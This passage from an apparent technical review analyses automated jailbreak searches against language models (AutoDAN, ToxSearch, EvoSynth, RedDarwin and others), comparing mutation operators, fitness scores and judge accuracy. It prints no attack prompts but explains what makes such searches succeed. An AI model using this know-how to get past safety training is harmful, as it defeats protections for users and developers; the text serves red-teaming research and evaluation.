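Both versions attacked the same 520 requests, so the samples aren't independent. If the two versions tend to fail on the same requests, the true standard error is smaller, and comparing them request by request would give a more precise answer. The calculation also leaves out the randomness of the search, which could produce different totals on a second run. Dong and colleagues note that researchers usually summarise evolutionary results over several independent runs, with medians, ranges and confidence intervals, but Liu and colleagues report a single figure for each version.

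Liu and colleagues also plot the loss (the fitness with its sign reversed) during a search. AutoDAN-GA's loss levels off early while AutoDAN-HGA's keeps falling, which they take as a sign that the simpler version is stuck. The plot supports their explanation of why the hierarchy helps, but it can't show how often the simpler version gets stuck across 520 searches.

The ablation added each part on top of the earlier ones, so it can't show how much the word rounds would add without GPT-4's rewording or with a weaker starting prompt. It also never removed crossover, so the value of exchanging sentences remains untested.

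*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) tested crossover in a different genetic algorithm against GPT-4o-mini. In each generation, the full version made five new prompts by crossover and five by mutation, while the alternatives made all ten by one method. Over five runs of each version, refusals fell fastest with both operators and slowest with crossover alone. Mutation was thus more useful than crossover in this test, though crossover still helped. The result may not carry over to AutoDAN, which mutates only 1% of its children.

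### Rewording by a model or from a dictionary

The gain from GPT-4's mutation is surprisingly large for such a rare operation. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the useful variety the rewrites introduce. But AutoDAN also uses GPT-4 to create the initial population, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the version without GPT-4 mutation still began with GPT-4's rewordings. If it didn't, the 14.6-point gain combines the effects of GPT-4's initial rewordings and its later mutations.

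In a smaller experiment on 100 requests to Llama 2, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the initial population alone. They replaced GPT-4's rewordings of the DAN prompt with versions in which each word had a 10% chance of being swapped for a synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of related words. AutoDAN-GA's success rate, measured by the phrase list, was 51% with the GPT-4 versions and 33% with the WordNet versions.

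With only 100 requests, the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The gap is close to the 14.6-point effect of GPT-4's mutation in the ablation, which is consistent with the benefit coming mainly from the initial population.

GPT-4's rewordings read better than the WordNet ones, because the WordNet method swaps in synonyms without checking that they suit the sentence. Liu and colleagues found GPT-4's versions more fluent when they examined individual cases. GPT-4 also changes sentence structure, while the WordNet method leaves the structure and about 90% of the words unchanged. The WordNet population may have been too uniform for crossover to have much effect. Raising the 10% swap rate would have tested this, but it would have made the prompts somewhat less readable.

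### Llama 2 with a system prompt

The 60.8% result comes from Llama 2 without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt, but they give no success rate for this setting, so the size of the drop is unknown. They compare the poor performance to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a training signal becomes too weak to guide a network's next step.

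In *HarmBench*'s test, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% of 400 requests to Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 32.5% for GCG and 0.8% for sending the requests unchanged. On Vicuna-7b, AutoDAN succeeded on 66.0% and GCG on 65.5%.

The system prompt may not explain this failure, because the tests differ in several other ways. HarmBench uses its own requests, including some for copyrighted text, and its own trained classifier to judge the replies. To save money, it also replaces the closed models that some attacks rely on with an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, and the paper says this can make those attacks less effective. The result does show that AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama 2 depends on the test conditions.

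All three models date from 2023 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so AutoDAN's success rates on them are a poor guide to how it would perform against a current model. Researchers still use AutoDAN as a standard baseline. *CRaFT*, for example, ran it in 2026 with the original crossover, mutation and elite rates.

### Other attacks called AutoDAN

Two other attacks have similar names but work differently. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used the name AutoDAN, for an attack that uses gradients to produce readable prompts. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor by some of the same researchers as the original, but it isn't a genetic algorithm. It has no population of competing prompts and no crossover.

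In AutoDAN-Turbo, one language model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a third model scores the reply. When one prompt scores higher than another, a fourth model describes the difference as a strategy and stores it in a library. To choose a strategy for the next attempt, the program finds earlier replies similar to the latest one and retrieves the strategies that raised the score most after those replies. The program needs only the text of the target's replies, so it also works on models whose probabilities are hidden. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) extends this system and tests it on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

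## What changes when a language model does the mutating and recombining?

AutoDAN has GPT-4 rewrite about one child prompt in a hundred. Later searches use a language model to make nearly every child. The program still scores candidates and selects parents, but the children are readable, and the model can use the parent's score or the target's reply to guide its changes.

### Why random edits break text

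Most words don't fit at most positions in a sentence. If one token in 100 fit at a given position, a random replacement would leave the sentence readable 1% of the time, and five random replacements would do so about once in 10 billion tries.

Edits also depend on each other. Turning "the boy lost his boat" into a sentence about girls requires replacing "boy" with "girls" and "his" with "their". A search that changes one word at a time first has to produce a sentence that means something else, such as "the girls lost his boat".

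Computer code breaks more easily, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that mutating code character by character leaves far too many possible edits to search. Most genetic programming (the evolution of programs) therefore works with larger pieces, such as whole if/else statements, arranged in a tree. The pieces keep the code valid, but a person has to choose them in advance.

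A language model has learned from its training text which words and lines of code go together. When it rewords the sentence about the boy, it chooses each word to fit the others, so it can change "boy" and "his" in one step.

### From evolving code to evolving prompts

Researchers used language models to mutate programs before they used them to mutate prompts. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) uses a diff model, which is trained to predict a human programmer's edit from the original file and the programmer's short note about the change. To mutate a program, the search picks a note at random from a fixed list of generic ones, and the model makes an edit to match. The mutations therefore resemble changes a programmer might make. The search uses them to evolve programs for simulated creatures that travel over terrain.

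*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes a general version in which each evolutionary operator is a prompt to a language model. The researcher writes these prompts and doesn't need to train a special model.

In 2023, the same idea spread from code to other kinds of text, including prompts. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) cites three of the main examples. Language model crossover places several parents one after another in a prompt, and the model's continuation becomes the child. Given "a brisk walk by the river" and "a slow drive along the coast", the model might continue with "a slow walk along the river". EvoPrompt uses a language model to carry out the steps of a genetic algorithm or of differential evolution, a related method that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Promptbreeder evolves both the prompts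 and the instructions it gives the model for mutating them.

Language model crossover is a general way to recombine text. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder improve prompts for ordinary tasks and measure a prompt's fitness by how well a model does the task with it. A jailbreak search can use the same operators with a different fitness measure.

### Rewriting and merging

The simplest operator is a blind rewrite. The model receives a parent prompt and a general instruction, such as to paraphrase it, but no information about how the parent performed. AutoDAN's mutation works this way. The edits are fluent but not aimed at improving the prompt, so only selection guides the search.

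In an informed rewrite, the model also receives the parent's score, the best prompts so far or the target's reply. A score of 2 out of 10 shows only that the parent did badly. The reply can show whether the target refused outright, misunderstood the request or answered part of it, and each failure calls for a different change. But the rewrite depends on the model's diagnosis, and if the model makes the same wrong diagnosis each time, all the children will share the same mistake.

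In a merge, the model receives two parent texts and writes one that combines them. AutoDAN's crossover needs parents whose sentences line up, but a model can merge texts with different structures. From "The shop opens at nine and sells bread" and "Our café by the river closes at six", it could produce "Our shop by the river opens at nine and closes at six". The result reads well but loses both the bread and the café. Cutting and joining keeps every inherited word intact, while a model may drop the phrase that made a parent work.

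### How ToxSearch compared 12 operators

ToxSearch runs ten mutation operators and two crossover operators in the same search. It looks for questions that lead a model to write toxic text, and its fitness is a toxicity score between 0 and 1 from Google's Perspective API, a service for moderating comments. This is a slightly different problem from jailbreaking, because a calm, complete answer to a dangerous request could score low while an insult could score high.

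The target and the mutating model are both compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each run starts from the same 100 harmful questions and lasts 50 generations. An early version with a fixed population size quickly settled on a single topic, so Shelar and Desell let the population grow. A prompt counts as elite if its score is within 30% of the best so far, and the program removes prompts that score 3% of the best or less. If the best score is 0.50, prompts that score at least 0.35 are elite, and the program removes those that score 0.015 or less.

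The program normally picks one elite parent and one other at random. If the best score hasn't improved over the last five generations, it picks one elite and two others, to widen the search. If average fitness is falling, it picks two elites and one other. It then applies every mutation operator to every parent, and both crossovers to every pair.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Invalid children include refusals by the mutating model, texts that aren't questions and failures to follow the instruction. The last column leaves out invalid children and duplicates.

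| Operator | Invalid | Elite, of all children | Elite, of valid new children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite informed by the ten best prompts | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Replace words with opposites | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Blank out a word and refill it | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Negate the main terms | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Translate and translate back | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
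| Add a harmful theme | 39.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Add typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Change the style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Merge two parents' meaning | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Pair similar sentences from two parents | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes are the best use of a fixed budget and that the informed rewrite is too erratic to use often. But in their results, the informed rewrite produced the most elite prompts, even with its many invalid children counted as failures. They also say it has high variance, but the standard deviation of its score changes was 0.11, slightly below the 0.12 to 0.13 of the other mutations.

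They also note that the informed rewrite's children had the steepest average fall in toxicity, 0.18, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the rest. But they measured that fall from the best of the ten prompts the model had received, which nearly always makes the fall look larger. For other mutations, they compared each child with its own parent. The informed rewrite also had an advantage, since it always worked from the best prompts while the others worked from a mixture of good and mediocre parents. The experiment therefore can't show how much the information itself helped.

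The crossover that pairs similar sentences was the only operator that never produced an invalid child. It matches sentences by their embeddings and joins them without having a language model write anything. Its two elite rates imply that about 77% of its children were duplicates, which explains why it produced so few elite prompts overall. According to the paper's text, this crossover had the highest elite rate among valid new children, but in the table the informed rewrite has a much higher rate.

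The differences in elite rates are also uncertain. Shelar and Desell compared 66 pairs of operators on the share of all children that became elite. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between refilling a blanked-out word and pairing sentences. In contrast, 34 pairs differed significantly in their invalid rates. The experiment is good evidence about which operators waste calls, but much weaker evidence about which find the best prompts.

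In ToxSearch, every operator lowered the score on average. Progress came from selection, which kept the few children that did better. Some of the successful operators would be hard to use in a jailbreak search, which has to get an answer to a particular request. For example, swapping a word for its opposite can change the question's meaning. ToxSearch allows this because it rewards any toxic reply.

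### How NAAMSE decides when to mutate

ToxSearch applies all its operators in every generation, whereas *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) uses the latest score to decide whether to mutate at all. NAAMSE tests AI agents, models that can use tools and work through a task over several turns. It starts with more than 128,000 adversarial prompts from public collections, groups them by meaning, and tries one at a time. A score from 0 to 100 measures how badly the agent failed.

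| Score | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | Move to a different group of prompts |
| 50 to below 80 | Try a prompt with a similar meaning |
| 80 to below 100 | Apply a stronger mutation |
| 100 | Treat this area as exhausted and move to a different group |

The rule saves the stronger mutations for prompts that already do well. It also leaves a prompt alone once it has fully succeeded, so the search doesn't keep producing variations of one weakness. NAAMSE also includes 50,000 harmless prompts, for which a refusal counts as the failure. These prevent an agent from appearing secure just by refusing everything. An agent that did so scored 4.5 on the adversarial prompts but 79.9 on the harmless ones.

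Pai and colleagues compared the full system with one version that could only explore and another that could only mutate, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Over ten steps, the full system averaged 79.8 and reached 100 three times. Exploration alone averaged 42.9 and reached 100 once, while mutation alone averaged 54.8 and never got above 80.4. Pai and colleagues conclude that exploration finds promising prompts and mutation strengthens them.

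That explanation is sensible, but each average comes from a single run of ten steps. The versions also got different first scores by luck, 80.4 for the full system and 47.4 for mutation alone. One of the full system's three perfect scores came from a similar prompt, without a mutation. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the mutations and judged the results, so a quirk of that model could affect all three roles. Three other models agreed that a sample of the prompts with perfect scores had succeeded, which supports the top scores but not those in the middle of the scale.

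### The costs of a mutating model

A random mutation takes almost no compute, while a language model needs at least one call for each child. With two parents, ToxSearch makes 20 children by mutation and two by crossover per generation. With three parents, it makes 30 and six. A run of 50 generations would then attempt between 1,100 and 1,800 children, if each operator produces one child per use. Nearly all of them need a call to the mutating model, and those made by translating a prompt into another language and back need two. A query budget that counts only calls to the target omits these calls.

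The mutating model may also have had safety training. Two of ToxSearch's operators produced at least half of their children in invalid form, partly because Llama refused to write them. If the mutating model refuses the most openly harmful rewrites most often, the search will lose more of those candidates than others, as well as some of its budget. Researchers can use a more compliant model, but the results then depend on that choice, as may have happened when *HarmBench* replaced closed models with Mixtral.

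Language models also tend to repeat certain wordings. If a model reworded a sentence in one of the same three ways 90% of the time, about 90 of every 100 children would be copies of three texts. Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, gives more variety but also more mistakes. ToxSearch uses a fairly high temperature of 0.9 for its mutating model. Judging by its published rates, no more than about 7% of the children from any operator that uses a language model were exact duplicates, though that figure doesn't include near-duplicates.

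Repeated rewriting may narrow the search further, because the same model preferences shape each new version. GPT-4's rewordings gave AutoDAN a better starting population than dictionary swaps did, but that involved only one round of rewriting. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly mutates a program, each time starting from the previous result. It treats each chain of mutations as a path through the space of possible programs and examines how these paths converge.

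### From prompts to programs

Unlike a prompt, which is a fixed piece of text, a program can write a different prompt for each request, read the reply and decide what to do next. For example, instead of using the prompt "describe a boat in ten words", a program could take any noun, ask for a ten-word description, count the words in the reply and ask again if there are too many. Improving the program improves its results for every noun.

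From late 2025, several groups began to evolve the programs that produce jailbreak prompts. Random mutation rarely works on such programs, but language models can write and edit code.

*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoSynth. Each individual in EvoSynth is a self-contained program that turns a request into the opening prompt of an attack. One language model proposes a general approach, a second writes the program, and a third uses it in a conversation with the target. When an attempt fails, the second model rewrites the code using the judge's assessment and the target's reply. It keeps revising until the program runs properly and scores above a set threshold.

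EvoSynth stores the finished programs with an estimate of how useful each one is. After a program earns a reward R, the estimate Q changes to

new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × R

If rewards run from 0 to 1, a success raises a program's estimate from 0.50 to 0.55. EvoSynth then chooses programs at random, using a softmax that favours higher estimates. At the default setting, it would choose a program with an estimate of 0.8 over one with 0.5 about 65% of the time. EvoSynth changes a single program step by step, without crossover, so it is closer to repeated revision than to a genetic algorithm with competing parents.

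EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of requests across seven models, using at most 180 queries to the target per request. The best alternative, a team of language models called X-Teaming, averaged 85.7%. The two methods were within two percentage points of each other on three models. The largest gap was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where EvoSynth reached 85.5% and X-Teaming 52.5%.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the model that writes programs with a simpler alternative, the average fell to 68.1%, a bigger drop than for any other part. Because that model also revises the code after failures, we can't tell from this result how much the revision adds. About 90% of attempts succeeded within six rounds of refinement.

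### Programs that have to stay consistent

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoJail, which keeps a population of ten and uses both mutation and crossover. Each individual has four parts: a plain-language description of an idea, two code functions, and a prompt template. The second function must reverse the first.

This requirement makes blind edits especially risky. Suppose one function multiplies a number by 3 and adds 2, while the other subtracts 2 and divides by 3. The first turns 5 into 17, and the second turns 17 back into 5. If a mutation changes the 3 to a 4 in the first function only, the pair turns 5 into 22 and then into about 6.7. A useful mutation has to change both functions together, which a language model can do because it rewrites them as a pair.

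EvoJail tests each new pair, and if one fails, the model gets the error message and up to ten chances to repair it. For mutation and crossover, the model also receives a label showing whether each parent's success rate was higher than, lower than or the same as that of its own parents. This is much less feedback than EvoSynth provides, because the label doesn't explain why the success rate changed.

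Each generation adds five children by mutation and five by crossover. The program then keeps the ten individuals that best combine a high success rate with fluent replies, so a candidate can survive by being strong on either measure. The program makes its final selection from a separate archive of individuals from every generation.

Hong and colleagues tested EvoJail on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, all small or old models. On a measure that combines both goals, it did better than six existing attacks in 15 of 18 tests. All three losses were on GPT-4.1 nano, where a hand-designed attack also beat it on both sets of unseen questions. DeepSeek-V3 both designed the individuals and judged whether they succeeded, so the search could have favored prompts that exploited that judge's errors.

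### How RedDarwin builds on published attacks

RedDarwin, from October 2026, starts with 47 published jailbreak methods, including AutoDAN-Turbo. Its researchers turned each into a program called a skill. A skill takes a request, a target model and some settings, and returns the conversation and the final reply. It can include its own search, several turns of conversation and calls to other models, and RedDarwin can change any of these.

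A coding agent based on the Kimi K3 model does the mutating and recombining. It can revise one skill, combine two, or write a new one without assigned parents. The agent receives full transcripts of successful and failed attempts, the success rate, and a record of what earlier candidates tried. It diagnoses a failure, edits the code and tests it again. A candidate joins the population only if it beats its parent, or both parents if it combines two skills. The record of what rejected candidates tried remains available.

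One rejected combination had a success rate of 36.5%, 24 points below that of its stronger parent. RedDarwin still used it as a parent in two later combinations. One of these succeeded on every development request with all four target models, so discarding the rejected combination completely would have lost a useful part.

### Choosing parents by their offspring

A good method doesn't always make a good parent. One that often fails may contain an idea that works well inside another program. When RedDarwin chooses pairs to combine, it therefore rates each skill by the success of its offspring. For skill i, it draws a number θᵢ from

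Beta( 1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c)) )

where the sums cover the skill's offspring c, and R(c) is an offspring's average success rate as a number from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) is a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it becomes narrower as a and b grow. Suppose there are three skills:

| Skill | Offspring so far | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
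| A | Two, with success rates of 90% and 70% | Beta(2.6, 1.4) | 0.65 |
| B | Four, averaging 35% | Beta(2.4, 3.6) | 0.40 |
| C | None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |

In the usual version of this rule, the program draws one number for each skill and selects the skills with the highest draws. A has the best record, but C, which is untested, still gets chances because its draw will beat A's 35% of the time. If A had 20 offspring averaging 80%, its distribution would be Beta(17, 5), with a mean of 0.77, and C would beat it only 23% of the time. The formula doesn't use a skill's own success rate.

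*RedDarwin* lists the parents of all 15 combinations. One skill was a parent of seven of them, and those seven had an average success rate of about 95%. On its own, that skill succeeded on 75.5% of requests after revision, and four other revised skills scored higher. The rule for choosing parents should work this way, but 15 combinations are too few to show that it chooses better than chance. The formula also credits both parents equally, so a weak skill can get a good rating because its partner is strong.

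### What RedDarwin's results support

Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Both figures come from the same 50 AdvBench requests and four models that the agent used while revising the code, so they overstate what the skills would achieve elsewhere. AutoDAN-Turbo was one of the three methods that got worse, falling from 13.5% to 2.5%.

The results also differ widely between targets. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the individual results average about 5% before revision and 13% after it, compared with about 23% and 59% on the other three models. Five of the 47 revised methods account for more than 60% of the successes on Luna.

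For a fairer test, the researchers stopped the evolution and tried 50 new requests from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. They selected the 11 evolved skills and five original methods that had done best during development. These are the average success rates:

| Test | Original methods | Evolved skills |
|---|---|---|
| New requests, all seven models | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| New requests, the three models not used in evolution | 37.5% | 64.6% |

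On the four development models, the evolved skills fell only from about 92% to 85% when the requests were new. Changing the model made a bigger difference, and the results varied widely among the three new models. The evolved skills did far better than the original methods on GLM-5.3 Flash and MiniMax M3, but on Gemini 3.8 Flash they averaged 45.5%, compared with 46.0% for the original methods.

In another test, a coding agent could choose among the skills and adapt them, calling the target at most ten times per request. It succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 46 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because there were only 50 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 81% to 97% for Claude and 67% to 89% for Gemini.

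Some of that success may come from the agent rather than the evolved skills. On 20 requests to Gemini, the same agent succeeded on 5 without skills, 10 with the original methods and 15 with the full set. The last gain suggests that evolution helped, but a difference of five requests could be due to chance.

All these results come from RedDarwin's own researchers and use a single judge, an earlier release of one of the target models, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two people checked a sample of replies and agreed with the judge on 95% and 96% of them. They counted 42% and 45% as successes, while the judge counted 47%, so the judge seems to overcount successes slightly.

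The ten-call limit also excludes the work of building the skills. *RedDarwin* reports an average of 156 language-model requests and about seven hours per evolved candidate, including pauses. Over the 72 sessions with complete records, that comes to roughly 11,000 requests and 500 hours.

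## What does the search use as its fitness score?

An ideal fitness score would measure how fully and usefully a reply answers the harmful request. Only a person who knows the subject can judge that properly, and a search may produce thousands of replies, too many for anyone to read. Programs therefore use substitute measures, or proxies, that a computer can calculate, and four of these are common.

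| Fitness | Access needed | Cost | Detail among failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target likelihood | Token probabilities | One pass through the target, no reply | Very fine | Rewards a compliant opening that leads into a refusal |
| Similarity to a reference text | Replies only | A reply, plus a small embedding model | Fine | Rewards a reply that stays on topic without helping |
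| No refusal phrases | Replies only | A reply | None, since all failures tie | Rejects an answer that ends with a warning |
| Judge's verdict | Replies only | A reply, plus at least one call to a second model | Depends on the scale | Rewards replies that only look harmful |

### The probability of a compliant opening

AutoDAN's fitness score is the logarithm of the likelihood that the model begins its response with a given compliant opening. Liu and colleagues target the opening because they can't specify the right answer to every harmful question in advance, but one form of compliant opening suits nearly all of them.

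The words of the compliant opening are fixed in advance, so a single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its tokens, while generating a 300-token reply takes about 300 passes. The score also distinguishes between prompts that fail. Suppose two prompts get the same one-line refusal, but the compliant opening has a probability of one in a billion after the first prompt and one in a million after the second. Any score computed from the replies would be the same for both, but here their fitness is −20.7 and −13.8, so the search ranks the second higher.

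The score measures only the opening of the response, but a model can write that opening and then refuse, or give a full answer that begins differently.

### Similarity to a reference text

A program that sees only replies can turn the reply and a reference text into embeddings, a and b, and measure the angle between them:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Open Sesame uses cosine similarity to compare replies with a compliant opening. The similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing the two texts point in the same direction.

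Embeddings can match texts that share few words. "Fix a bicycle" and "repair a bike" share only "a" among their five distinct words, so their word overlap is 0.2, but an embedding model would place them close together. But a text's subject strongly affects its embedding, so a refusal that names the subject ("I can't explain how to repair a bike") may also score well. Subtracting the similarity to a typical refusal, as GAS-Leak-LLM does, lowers such scores but doesn't address replies that neither refuse nor answer the request, such as a short history of the bicycle.

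*ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores a readable prompt by how similar the target model's reply is to a harmful reference reply. It measures similarity using embeddings from RoBERTa, a small language model. The benefit over Open Sesame's score depends on how complete the reference replies are, and AdvBench supplies only a short compliant opening for each request.

ForgeDAN keeps a population of 10 prompts and runs for at most five generations. The two fittest prompts survive unchanged, and mutated versions of the rest fill the other eight places, so in the published pseudocode the two fittest never become parents. ForgeDAN doesn't use crossover, and its 11 kinds of mutation range from swapping letters to reordering clauses. The program discards any child whose meaning strays too far from the starting prompt. If it stores the scores of the two fittest prompts, a search needs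 at most 42 replies from the target.

A separate check decides whether the search has succeeded. One classifier decides whether the reply complies and another whether its content is harmful, and a jailbreak must pass both. ForgeDAN runs this check only on the fittest prompt in each generation, so an inaccurate fitness score can cause the search to miss a successful jailbreak. If the fittest prompt's reply is on topic but useless, the prompt fails the check, survives as part of the elite, and may rank first again in the next generation. The program never checks a working prompt with a slightly lower similarity score.

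Cheng and colleagues report these success rates on AdvBench:

| Target model | ForgeDAN | AutoDAN-HGA | Hand-written DAN prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3% | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 26.5% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| TranSpec-13B (a private model) | 55.0% | 44.6% | 41.0% |

The AutoDAN figures look too low. On Gemma and Qwen, AutoDAN did worse than a hand-written prompt of the kind it is supposed to improve. When Cheng and colleagues tried its Qwen prompts on other requests, they succeeded 62.9% of the time, more than twice their success rate on the requests they were made for. Something probably went wrong with this baseline, so the size of ForgeDAN's lead is uncertain.

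To test the fitness score itself, Cheng and colleagues replaced similarity with cross-entropy, which for a fixed opening is the negative log-likelihood. The success rate fell from 98.3% to 5.8% on Gemma and from 55.0% to 12.1% on TranSpec. However, it isn't clear exactly what the replacement computed, because the paper attributes the cross-entropy score to AutoDAN but elsewhere wrongly describes AutoDAN's fitness score as word overlap.

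### The absence of refusal phrases

The simplest rule scores a reply 1 if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and 0 if it does. It needs no second model and always gives the same text the same score. But with a single request, every refusal scores 0, so the search has nothing to select on until some prompt works by chance. A universal attack can get a finer-grained score by averaging over many requests, since 50 requests allow 51 possible scores.

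The rule also misclassifies answers that carry a warning and nonsense that contains no refusal. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ForgeDAN's two classifiers with a phrase list, its success rate on Qwen fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. The search may have stopped too early, at replies that contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, or the list may have rejected real answers because of their warnings. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

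### A judge's verdict

A judge reads the request and the reply together, so it can in principle detect a late refusal or an empty answer. A yes-or-no verdict gives all failures the same score, as a phrase list does, while a graded verdict can rank them. The judge in *InfoFlood* (2025), for example, scores replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. A search using such a scale can favor a reply that scores 6 over one that scores 3, even though neither counts as a jailbreak.

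Some judges build the score from parts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes two of them. StrongREJECT gives 0 to any refusal and rates other replies on how convincing and how specific they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each:

score = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

Suppose the request is for a bread recipe, with weights of 0.5 for the ingredients, 0.3 for the method and 0.2 for the baking time. A reply that lists every ingredient, explains half the method and omits the baking time scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. JADES treats scores between 0.25 and 0.75 as partial success.

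Even these detailed scores may not distinguish one outright refusal from another. StrongREJECT gives every refusal a 0, so if all the starting prompts are refused, its scores can't show which prompt is closest to working. The target likelihood is most useful in this situation.

### Four candidates and three rankings

The table below shows how three of these measures might score the same four candidates. All the numbers are invented.

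| Candidate | What the reply does | Target likelihood | Similarity | Judge (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens compliantly, then refuses | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 |
| B | Discusses the topic without helping | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3 |
| C | Answers in its own words, then adds a warning | 0.001 | 0.65 | 9 |
| D | Refuses at once | 0.00001 | 0.40 | 1 |

By likelihood, they rank A, B, C, D. By similarity, they rank B, C, A, D. The judge puts C first and B second, with A and D tied. A search would therefore breed mainly from A, B or C, depending on which fitness score it used, but only C's reply would help an attacker.

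AutoDAN selects parents in proportion to the target likelihood, so it would choose A 90% of the time and C about once in 220 draws. Within a few generations, the population could mostly be prompts that produce one compliant sentence and then a refusal. A phrase list applied to the whole reply would pass only B, because A's refusal and C's warning both contain listed phrases.

Real searches often do better than this example because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. AutoDAN-HGA scored its prompts by likelihood alone, yet GPT-4 still judged most of Vicuna's replies to be successful jailbreaks.

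### How AutoDAN's judges compared with people

Liu and colleagues tested several judges on 50 replies, one for each of the first 50 AdvBench requests. Five people decided whether each reply answered the request, and their majority verdict served as the reference. They counted 7 of the 50 as successes.

| Judge | Overlap with the human majority | Successes counted | Of the 7 that people counted |
|---|---|---|---|
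| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 12 | 7 |
| Keyword list | 0.76 | 7 | 1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.76 | 11 | 3 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-30B (uncensored) | 0.74 | 18 | 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.56 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 37 | 3 |

The last column follows from the other two. The keyword list and the people each counted 7 successes and differed on 12 replies, so they had only one success in common. Both methods give an attack success rate of 14%, but the replies they count as successes are almost entirely different.

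Overlap can also make a poor judge look good when successes are rare. A judge that rejected every reply would agree with the people on 43 of 50, an overlap of 0.86, and would score higher than every judge here except GPT-4. GPT-4 found all seven real successes but added five false ones, which raised the measured success rate from 14% to 24%.

GPT-3.5's poor result may partly come from how Liu and colleagues scored blocked calls. OpenAI's service sometimes blocked the judge's call because its filter detected harmful content, and they counted each block as a successful jailbreak. They applied the same rule to GPT-4 but don't report how many blocks each model had.

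The sample has only 50 replies, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's overlap runs from about 79% to 96%. All 50 came from GCG attacks on Llama 2, and GPT-4 may be more or less accurate on replies to AutoDAN's prompts.

### How reliable are newer judges?

In favourable conditions, judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 replies. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one of them on 97.1% and the other on 94.9%, while GPT-4o agreed with them on 92.5% and 88.5%.

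Mu compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five used the same uncensored Qwen model, so differences between them came mainly from how each one reached its verdict. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, is a model trained for the task. On the first set, which had 400 replies, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

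The second set has 330 replies and leaves out plain refusals, which makes it harder. On this set the JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall yes-or-no verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successes were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 replies as successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 of the 73 real ones. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the overall success rate, which comes out at 26% instead of 22%, but not in a search, where each false success can become a parent.

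JADES was the most accurate method on both sets. Its developers created the first set, which may have favoured it, but JailMeter's developers, who built a rival method, created the second. The target models in both sets are old, and the newest is GPT-4o mini.

The choice of judge model also matters. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tests three on 279 conversations that two doctoral students had labelled. It reports their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of declared successes that are real) with recall (the share of real successes found):

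F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that success rates for the same target models differed by about 30% between two recent judges.

Even the ranking of judging methods can change. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) measures the average distance between a judge's score and a human score. On StrongREJECT's own set of labelled replies, the StrongREJECT method had an average error of about 0.39, compared with 0.19 for a plain language-model judge. Yet the plain judge's F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the model. Only 21% of the replies were successes, so a judge could miss most of the successes and still have a low average error.

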